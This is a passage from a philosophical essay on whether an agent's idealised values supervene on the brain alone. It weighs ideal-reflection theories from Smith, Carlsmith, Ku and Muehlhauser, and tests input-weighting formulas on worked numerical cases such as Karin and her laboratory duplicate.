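If a brain reached the same conclusions whatever experiences it was given, the weights on those experiences would have no effect, because the average of identical results is the same however we weight them. Different brains could still reach different conclusions.

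In the 1990s Smith defended a much stronger kind of convergence, on which all fully rational agents would want the same things to happen in any given circumstances. If that is true, any environment that makes Tomas fully rational will lead him to the same desires, whatever order he hears the arguments in. The brain-only thesis would then be true of idealised preferences, but for the rather disappointing reason that everyone, including Tomas and his duplicate, would have the same ideal values.

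In his 2025 chapter, Smith argues for something more limited. He starts from the idea that an agent is something with two capacities, to know what the world is like and to realise its desires in it. An ideal agent has both to the highest degree and *robustly*, so that they don't depend on luck. But people exist over time, and a person's earlier self can sabotage her later self by deceiving herself or neglecting to develop an ability she will need. If she avoids this only because she happens not to want to do it, her later capacities aren't robust.

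Smith concludes that an ideal agent must intrinsically want to have these capacities and not to interfere with their use. A similar argument applies to other people, who can also deceive her or get in her way. So ideal agents must live among other ideal agents, all of whom want everyone to have such capacities and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them. Apart from these desires to help and not to interfere, what ideal agents want can vary.

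One can object to the step that makes robustness part of the ideal. A burglar who knows a great deal and is very good at getting what he wants may not see why he would be a better *agent* if he could also count on never wanting to harm his future self. Smith would answer that, without this assurance, the burglar's desires could interfere with his use of his abilities. That seems true, but it may not be a defect by the burglar's own standards.

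Even if the argument succeeds, it settles little about Tomas's values. Ideal reflection would give him and his duplicate the same two desires in every environment, but neither desire determines whether he should love Schubert or own very little. Smith leaves those questions open. He also thinks that the relative weights of helping, not interfering and doing as one likes are vague. More reflection might make them precise. If it doesn't, he suggests that people settle on definite weights for practical purposes, through personal commitments or social rules. Duplicates in different societies might then have to act on different weights, though their ideal desires would be equally vague.

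### Carlsmith's case for indeterminacy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks it quite possible that there is no single answer to what an idealised version of a person would want. He is writing about what is valuable for a person, but his arguments apply equally to what she would care about after ideal reflection. He points out that she may end up with very different values depending on the order in which she learns facts, reads books and has experiences, even if she eventually gets through all of them.

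In one of his examples, a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. A woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that it would convert her too. Before reading it, she regards it as a kind of brainwashing, but afterwards she would say that it had opened her eyes. To decide whether her ideal reflection should include the novel, we have to choose between these two judgements, and no independent fact about her values makes either one correct.

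Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing the procedure:

- We could look for a procedure that is best whatever the person's attitudes. Full information is the obvious candidate, but facts alone don't settle conflicts between final preferences, and a mind that could hold all the facts might be too unlike hers for her to trust it.
- We could use the procedure that she now favours. But she may be as divided about procedures as about pianos, and her choice might vary with the weather or what she had for breakfast. This method also makes her present views about reflection immune to correction, which is odd when the purpose of reflecting is to correct her views.
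- We could use the procedure that she would favour after idealisation. But we would need to know which idealisation, and many bad ones would approve of themselves, just as careful brainwashers could leave Beth grateful to the dean.

Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem, because any stopping point seems arbitrary. If ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, we can ask why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or why nobody checked the checkers. A more modest method is to improve a person in small steps, each of which she approves in advance. Carlsmith thinks this is reasonable practical advice, and it would probably keep Tomas away from anything he would now regard as brainwashing. But two series of approved steps can lead in different directions, so the method doesn't guarantee a unique result.

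Carlsmith allows that the indeterminacy may be limited. Hardly any idealised version of a person would devote her life to eating bricks, so she would be making a mistake if she did. Where her idealised versions disagree, he thinks she has to choose which to listen to, and this choice partly creates her values. On this view, Tomas can't find out whether he ideally loves music by working out what he would want after a year, because he still has to decide how much weight to give that imagined version of himself.

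This indeterminacy is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to read a complete set of ideal values from a brain. Tomas and his duplicate would share it, however, so it doesn't refute the brain-only thesis. The thesis fails only if something outside the brain resolves the indeterminacy differently for each man.

### Counting every continuation

Including every continuation, as Ku does, doesn't yet give an answer, because the continuations disagree and the program needs a weight for each one. The approach may therefore still need something outside to resolve it.

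Counting every possible sequence of signals to Tomas's eyes and ears equally won't work. Most are meaningless static, and a year of static would probably drive him mad. Agential identity would rule out many of these sequences, since the changes they caused would not come from his standards. But even among the sensible continuations that remain, the weight each one gets depends on how we list them. If we list a year with his aunt and a year with his friend, each gets half the weight. If we divide the year with his friend into twelve versions, according to the month in which the friend first mentions his own possessions, the aunt's share falls to one thirteenth, though nothing about Tomas has changed.

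Two of Ku's three factors are how well Tomas would meet his own standards in a hypothetical environment and how much distortion he would undergo there. Both depend only on his brain and that environment, not on where he actually lives, so his duplicate gets the same scores. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* lists the third factor, likelihood, without specifying whose probabilities it refers to. If they are the real chances of what will happen to Tomas, a musical aunt next door will give Schubert more weight in his ideal values than in his duplicate's, even if neither man knows yet who his neighbours are.

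## Weighting inputs by the agent's own expectations

The likelihoods used to weight Tomas's possible futures could instead come from the expectations in his own brain. He is fairly sure that he will keep seeing his friends this year, and almost certain that nobody will put wires in his head. If these expectations set the weights, an aunt he doesn't know about makes no difference, because she hasn't yet affected what he expects.

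Ku's program has both a model of the world and each brain's credences, so it could take probabilities from either. She doesn't specify which she means, so we should judge the subjective version on its merits without attributing it to her.

### Why electrodes should count for less

A theory that includes every possible input must include some that nobody would call reflection. Suppose a surgeon could set how much Karin cares about friendship by turning a dial connected to an electrode. Everyone's brain, including hers, is disposed to respond to the dial. If the same setting produces the same preference in every patient, we learn nothing about Karin from the result. By contrast, her response to a friend's advice depends on her memories, tastes and standards.

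This can't be the whole explanation, because nearly all parents come to love their babies, and we don't dismiss that love as uninformative. But most people would agree that some responses are a poor guide to what a person cares about. Loeb similarly thinks it is plausible to link a person's good to her motivations, but not to "just any motivations she might have". He is thinking of motivations that rest on a mistaken or incomplete grasp of the facts, whereas an electrode can produce an alien motivation without any factual mistake.

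Drugs raise the same problem. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author, is about the difficulty of working out one person's "coherent extrapolated volition", an idea Yudkowsky proposed for humanity as a whole. In a comment on it, Yudkowsky imagines himself as a heroin addict who thinks heroin is a wonderful idea. He doesn't want this to count as a reason to give him heroin now. He would rather use his current values to judge the experiences he might have than give weight to every desire those experiences would create.

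Muehlhauser and his co-author discuss a parliament of simulated versions of one person and warn that its members may need careful selection. If most of the lives a person could lead would drive her insane, choosing members at random might lead to "a vote by the mad".

One remedy is to give more weight to normal operating conditions, the range of inputs under which a brain ordinarily works. We judge a watch by how well it keeps time on a wrist, not next to a strong magnet. Ku's correction for distortion, "agential identity", partly does this. But an input as ordinary as an advertisement can distort a person's values, and someone in abnormal conditions, such as a castaway on an island, may reflect very carefully by her own standards.

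### Three ways to define normal conditions

The simplest definition is that an input is normal to the extent that it actually happens. If we count only the agent's own inputs, a duplicate who is about to spend a year in a laboratory gets different weights from one who is staying at home. If we count the inputs of everyone in the agent's world, both duplicates get the same weights, which one duplicate's year in the laboratory hardly affects. But a third duplicate, in a possible world where most people live in laboratories, gets different weights. Counting everyone's inputs therefore saves the weak form of the brain-only thesis, which compares agents within a single world, but not the strong form.

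Counting every brain in exactly the agent's state has the same limit, and it would also include any "Boltzmann brains" in that state. Physicists worry about these brains, which would form by chance from scattered matter, complete with false memories. *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2025) treats them as one of the cases in which facts about the world don't settle what an agent should expect to experience next. If the universe contained more Boltzmann copies of Karin than ordinary ones, the most frequent inputs to a brain in her state would be those of empty space, and we could learn very little from them about how much she cares about her friends.

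None of this needs to be a problem for someone who already rejects the brain-only thesis, such as the commenter on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* who compared people to thermostats and arrived at "a sort of holism". On that view, the environment can reasonably help determine which conditions are normal.

A second definition counts an input as normal if the brain's mechanisms evolved to deal with it. Electrodes would then stay abnormal even if everyone had them. But novels and recorded music are recent too, and it is hard to say whether a brain that evolved for talking and listening also evolved for them. The definition also gives us at best a division into normal and abnormal inputs, but we need a weight for each input. We could take the weights from the lives of our ancestors, but then Tomas's ideal values would depend on how often people met strangers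 a hundred thousand years ago. And Swampman, the accidental copy of Davidson, has no ancestors, so this definition gives him no weights. It could support the thesis only for duplicates with the same evolutionary past.

On the third definition, an input is normal to the extent that the agent's own brain expects it. If the agent's expectations are accurate, this gives the same weights as counting the agent's own inputs.

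A woman with Parkinson's disease might have a stimulator implanted in her brain to control her tremor. The pulses are frequent and she expects them, so they are normal on the first and third definitions, though not on the second. It would be odd to work out what she cares about by imagining a year without the device. In another case, Karin is in her kitchen in Bergen and her duplicate is in a laboratory made to look like it. The duplicate doesn't know that technicians are about to stimulate her brain with electrodes. The stimulation will soon be frequent for her, but she expects it no more than Karin does. Only the definition based on expectation guarantees that Karin and her duplicate get the same weights, wherever the duplicate is and however she came to exist.

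### The formula

Let U(b, i) be the utility function that an agent with brain b would have after reflecting under input i, where i covers everything that reaches the brain during the reflection. Let p(i) be the weight on that input, with all the weights adding up to 1. The idealised utility function is then:

*U∗(b) = Σ p(i) U(b, i)*

The symbol Σ means that we multiply each utility function by its weight and add up the results. We use this weighted average in place of Ku's social welfare function, which would combine rankings. An average requires more than a ranking does, because a unit of utility has to mean the same in every continuation. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* asks why a parliament should settle such comparisons within one person when few accept it as a final answer between people. This is a good question that an average doesn't answer, but the answer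 doesn't affect whether the brain-only thesis is true of U∗.

Suppose that p comes from b, so that p(i) is the probability that brain b itself assigns to i. We can then show that U∗ depends on b alone:

1. Take any two duplicates under our laws of nature. Both have brain b.
2. They have the same credences, provided that we interpret every brain by the same standard. So p(i) is the same for both, for every i.
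3. Leaving chance aside, the same brain under the same input ends up with the same preferences. So U(b, i) is also the same for both, for every i.
4. Every term in the sum is therefore the same for both, and so is the total.

The argument relies on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the transitivity of supervenience. If one set of properties supervenes on a second, and the second on a third, then the first supervenes on the third. Here the ideal values supervene on the weights and the simulated preferences together, and both supervene on the brain.

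Any other fixed rule for combining the continuations would do as well as an average. We could also multiply each p(i) by Ku's scores for optimality and agential identity, which are the same for duplicates. But the rule does have to be fixed, and a commenter on Ku's summary points out that a compromise between rankings varies with the ontology, the program's inventory of possible outcomes. Suppose a rule measures how strongly a continuation of Tomas prefers keeping the piano to selling it by counting places in his ranking. If he ranks lending it in between, the gap is two places. If the inventory splits lending into lending to a cousin and lending to the cousin's school, the gap is three. An inventory that varied with Tomas's surroundings would therefore let in an external fact, even if every weight came from his brain. Using the same inventory for everybody would avoid this.

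The formula also shows what happens if the weights come from the surroundings. Suppose they are p for one duplicate and q for the other. Their ideal values then differ by:

*Σ (p(i) − q(i)) U(b, i)*

This is zero if the brain would reach the same preferences under every input, or if the differences happen to cancel out. Otherwise the brain-only thesis is false for values defined this way.

Muehlhauser and his co-author describe David Sobel's objection that a person's outlook changes over time, so she has a different idealised self for each moment and it seems arbitrary to pick one. The question here is what the agent cares about at a particular moment, so the starting point for reflection isn't arbitrary. The stopping point is arbitrary, though, because a week alone and ten years alone would affect Karin differently, and someone has to choose the period. As with the standard sealed room,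 the thesis still holds as long as the choice is the same for everyone.

### Karin and her duplicate

Suppose that only three kinds of input are possible, and that Karin cares about just two things, friendship and achievement. After a year of conversation with friends, she would put a weight of 0.8 on friendship and 0.2 on achievement. After a year of isolation, the weight on friendship would be 0.5, and after a year of electrodes it would be 0.1. Her brain expects conversation with probability 0.90, isolation with 0.09 and electrodes with 0.01. Her ideal weight on friendship is then:

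*0.90 × 0.8 + 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.72 + 0.045 + 0.001 = 0.766*

Suppose the actual frequencies in Bergen match what she expects, so that weighting by frequency also gives 0.766. In the laboratory, however, the frequencies are 0.1 for conversation, 0.1 for isolation and 0.8 for electrodes. If these are the weights, the duplicate's ideal weight on friendship is:

*0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 + 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.21*

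Nobody has altered the duplicate yet. This morning she is in the same state as Karin and misses the same kind of company, but under this method her idealised preferences give much more weight to achievement than to friends. If we use her own expectations instead, she gets 0.766, the same as Karin.

| Source of the weights | Karin at home | Her duplicate in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Actual frequencies | 0.766 | 0.21 |
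| Actual frequencies, less weight on electrodes for distortion | 0.771 | 0.406 |
| Equal weights | 0.467 | 0.467 |
| The agent's own expectations | 0.766 | 0.766 |

Equal weights also give the two women the same figure, 0.467, which is the average of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. This keeps the thesis but gives up the idea of normal conditions, because a year of electrodes counts as much as a year of friends. As with Tomas's year with his friend, the figure also depends on how we list the inputs. Counting two kinds of electrode separately would lower it to 0.375.

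It is tempting to think that Ku's correction for distortion already solves the problem, since electrodes are about as distorting as an input can be. Suppose we multiply the weight on electrodes by 0.2 and then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again. With actual frequencies, the results are:

*At home: (0.72 + 0.045 + 0.002 × 0.1) / (0.90 + 0.09 + 0.002) = 0.7652 / 0.992 = 0.771*

*In the laboratory: (0.08 + 0.05 + 0.16 × 0.1) / (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.16) = 0.146 / 0.36 = 0.406*

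The gap is smaller but remains. Even if we ignored electrodes completely, the figures would be about 0.773 and 0.65, because conversation is ten times as frequent as isolation in Bergen but only equally frequent in the laboratory. A year alone needn't distort anything, since a person can think by her own standards in an empty room. So correcting for distortion, however strictly, does not restore the thesis as long as the other weights come from actual frequencies.

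### Delusion

The duplicate gets a sensible result only because she is wrong about her situation. Other mistakes can give results that are not sensible. Suppose Henrik's brain would respond to the three inputs just as Karin's would. He lives at home among friends, but he has the delusion that captors are coming for him, so he expects the laboratory mix of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Weighting the inputs by his expectations gives him 0.21.

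This doesn't contradict the brain-only thesis, because any duplicate of Henrik shares his delusion and so also gets 0.21. But the figure reflects his fear of electrodes, and it is hard to believe that this fear makes him care less about his friends.

We could correct the delusion first, as we would any other false belief, but that would turn the expectations in p into real chances. Henrik would rise to 0.766 and Karin's duplicate would fall to 0.21. Yudkowsky's comment describes a correction of this kind, in which an AI replaces a person's picture of the world with its own more accurate one and reruns its model of the person's decisions.

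A defender of the thesis therefore has to use true information to correct beliefs about means, but not to set the weights. She might justify this by saying that the weights measure the conditions a brain is set up to deal with and aren't meant as a forecast. This explains fairly well why the duplicate's mistake doesn't matter. It works less well for Henrik, because a delusion seems a bad guide to what his brain is set up for.

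A better reply is to correct Henrik's reasoning without giving him new information. Müller asks what an agent *should* believe it will experience next, as distinct from what it does believe. We can similarly let p(i) be the probability that the agent's own memories and present experience support. Henrik remembers forty years of dinners and no electrodes, so he should expect more dinners. The duplicate has the same memories as Karin, so she should expect what Karin should expect. Henrik and the duplicate then both end up near 0.766.

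These weights still depend on the brain alone, as long as the same standard of good reasoning applies to everybody. But they are no longer quite the agent's own expectations, and someone with a strange standard of evidence may object that the correction imposes ours. They also don't help a person whose memories and fears are both false.

### Captivity

Now suppose the technicians tell Karin's duplicate the truth and show her the equipment. Her expectations shift to 0.3 for conversation, 0.1 for isolation and 0.6 for electrodes, and her ideal weight on friendship becomes:

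*0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.24 + 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.35*

An hour ago it was 0.766, and nobody has switched anything on yet. The thesis permits this result because the duplicate's brain has changed, so she is no longer a duplicate of Karin. But many people would reject the result. A prisoner who learns that she won't see her friends for years doesn't care less about them as a result, and may well long for them more.

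Better reasoning doesn't help, because her fear is well founded. Multiplying the weight on electrodes by 0.2 to account for distortion raises her to about 0.58, still well below where she was. The method also makes ideal values easy to tamper with, because a captor could change them just by lying convincingly about having electrodes.

How bad this is depends on what the formula is for. Muehlhauser and his co-author offer their parliament as a way for an AI to find out, with reasonable accuracy, what is of value to someone, rather than as a definition of that value. If U∗ were likewise only an estimate, we could call 0.35 a bad estimate and look for a better one. But someone who uses U∗ to show that values depend on the brain alone needs it to be a definition, and then has to say that what the prisoner ideally cares about really has changed.

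Weighting inputs by what she expected before her capture would rely on a fact about her past, and the same present brain could have had a different past.

It is more promising to separate what the prisoner expects from what she regards as ordinary. She still knows what a normal year is like. If we ask how likely each input would be supposing she were living an ordinary life, she will presumably answer 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and we get 0.766 again. Her answer comes from her present brain, so it is consistent with the thesis, and the captor's lie no longer has much effect.

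This version is more believable than the simple one, but it makes upbringing very important. Someone who grew up in the laboratory would find electrodes ordinary, and a child of a harsh sect might find daily threats of hell ordinary. Their brains differ from Karin's, so these cases don't conflict with the thesis. But a critic who wanted normal conditions to protect people from such upbringings must find a standard of normality outside the agent.

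### Expectations about one's own choices

A person's actions partly determine which inputs reach her. According to Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), we sometimes choose actions that we know are very likely to change our values, such as becoming a parent. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) treats such choices as a problem of aggregating a person's selves.

For a method based on expectations, the difficulty is that the weights include a prediction of the person's own decision. Suppose that Nora, who is wondering whether to have a child, would put a weight of 0.3 on her career after ten years as a parent and 0.7 after ten years without children. If she thinks the two equally likely, her ideal weight on her career is 0.5. If she is 80 per cent sure that she will have a child, it is:

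*0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38*

Suppose she decides to have a child only if her ideal weight on her career is below 0.45. If she starts out thinking she is 50 per cent likely to have a child, she finds that the weight is 0.5 and decides against. She then expects no child, so the weight rises to 0.7, which confirms her decision. If she starts at 80 per cent, she finds that the weight is 0.38 and decides in favour, after which it falls to 0.3 and confirms that decision. She makes no mistake in either case. Nora's duplicate would start from the same prediction and reach the same decision, so the example is consistent with the thesis. But her ideal values depend on what she expects to decide, so they are little help in deciding.

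A defender can avoid the circle by attaching the weights to environments, which respond to what the agent does, rather than to fixed inputs. Nora then needs expectations only about how the world would respond to each thing she might do, and the simulated Nora makes the decision herself. This is an improvement, but her decision may depend on something as small as how well she slept. If it does, a bad night's sleep will exclude decades of possible experience from her ideal values.

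### Whether brains have the right expectations

So far we have assumed that Karin assigns a probability to each input. But a human retina has more than a hundred million light-sensitive cells, and nobody has a credence about the exact pattern of signals those cells will send next Saturday. Karin expects to have dinner with friends, which is compatible with an enormous number of possible patterns.

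To run the simulations, we have to divide Karin's 0.90 for conversation among particular conversations. How we divide it doesn't matter if they would all leave her at 0.8. But suppose conversation with honest friends would lead to 0.9 and conversation with flatterers to 0.5. If honest friends get three quarters of the weight, the average is still 0.8. If the two get equal shares, it is 0.7, and her final figure falls from 0.766 to 0.676. Karin may well have a view about how many of her friends are flatterers. At some level of detail, though, she will have no view, and a fixed rule will have to set the weights. Duplicates will still agree, but part of the answer will then come from the rule and not from Karin.

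Ku's theory may handle this better than most, because it builds all mental content from sense data. In principle, her program could look for expectations about the simplest sensory states and work up from there. An electrode that bypasses the senses is harder to fit in, because Karin can expect it only under some description, such as "someone will put a wire in my head", and which electrical signal would match that description depends on facts about surgery.

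We also have to describe the inputs narrowly, by how things would seem to the agent, because Karin and her duplicate each have a friend called Astrid, and these are different women. We can do this for an evening of conversation, provided that narrow content exists.

A different gap seems more damaging. The method gives no weight to arguments the agent has never thought of, because she has no credences about them. It would leave out a new idea that would change Karin's mind about friendship, even though one reason for idealising was to bring in what people have overlooked. She may reserve some probability for surprises, but that doesn't specify what a program should simulate.

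Measuring an agent's expectations from outside is less of a problem than it may seem, because the expectations themselves are still in her head. Ku says that a practical version of her AI could make its best guess from "human-related data" rather than directly from the brain. It might ask Karin what she expects, or notice that she packs an umbrella.

### A prior that favours simplicity

A defender could avoid reading expectations from brains by using the same input weights for every brain. These weights could be equal across all inputs, or they could come from a prior that favours simple inputs. *Introspective Bayes* describes the standard simplicity prior, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, in which each possible world is the output of a computer program and worlds with shorter descriptions are more likely. In a simple form of this prior, each extra bit in the shortest description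 halves the weight.

Such a prior would keep the brain-only thesis for the same reason that equal weights do. Applied directly to inputs, though, it has unwelcome results. Silence is very simple, and so is a steady electrical pulse, while a conversation is complicated. Suppose the shortest descriptions take 10 bits for isolation, 12 for electrodes and 20 for conversation, which is absurdly generous to conversation. The weights are then in the ratio 1,024 to 256 to 1, and Karin's ideal weight on friendship is:

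*(1,024 × 0.5 + 256 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.8) / 1,281 = 538.4 / 1,281 = 0.42*

Conversation gets less than a thousandth of the total weight. This is further from normal conditions than equal weights were.

The prior does better if we apply it to whole histories that include what the agent already remembers. A program that produces thirty years of dinners and then a sudden silence usually needs extra instructions for the change, so a history that continues as before tends to have a shorter description. Histories that resemble the life the agent remembers therefore get more weight. This is one way to make precise what Henrik's memories support, and it allows for ideas he has never considered, since a history can contain an argument that is new to him. Müller also uses this branch of mathematics, algorithmic information theory, to study what an agent should expect.

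This prior has the same drawbacks as the measure of compression in Ku's program, though using one programming language for everyone would again protect the thesis. But the prisoner in the laboratory is no better off, because her memories now include the equipment. The histories that best fit those memories may well include a year of electrodes, and she still has to rely on her own idea of an ordinary life.
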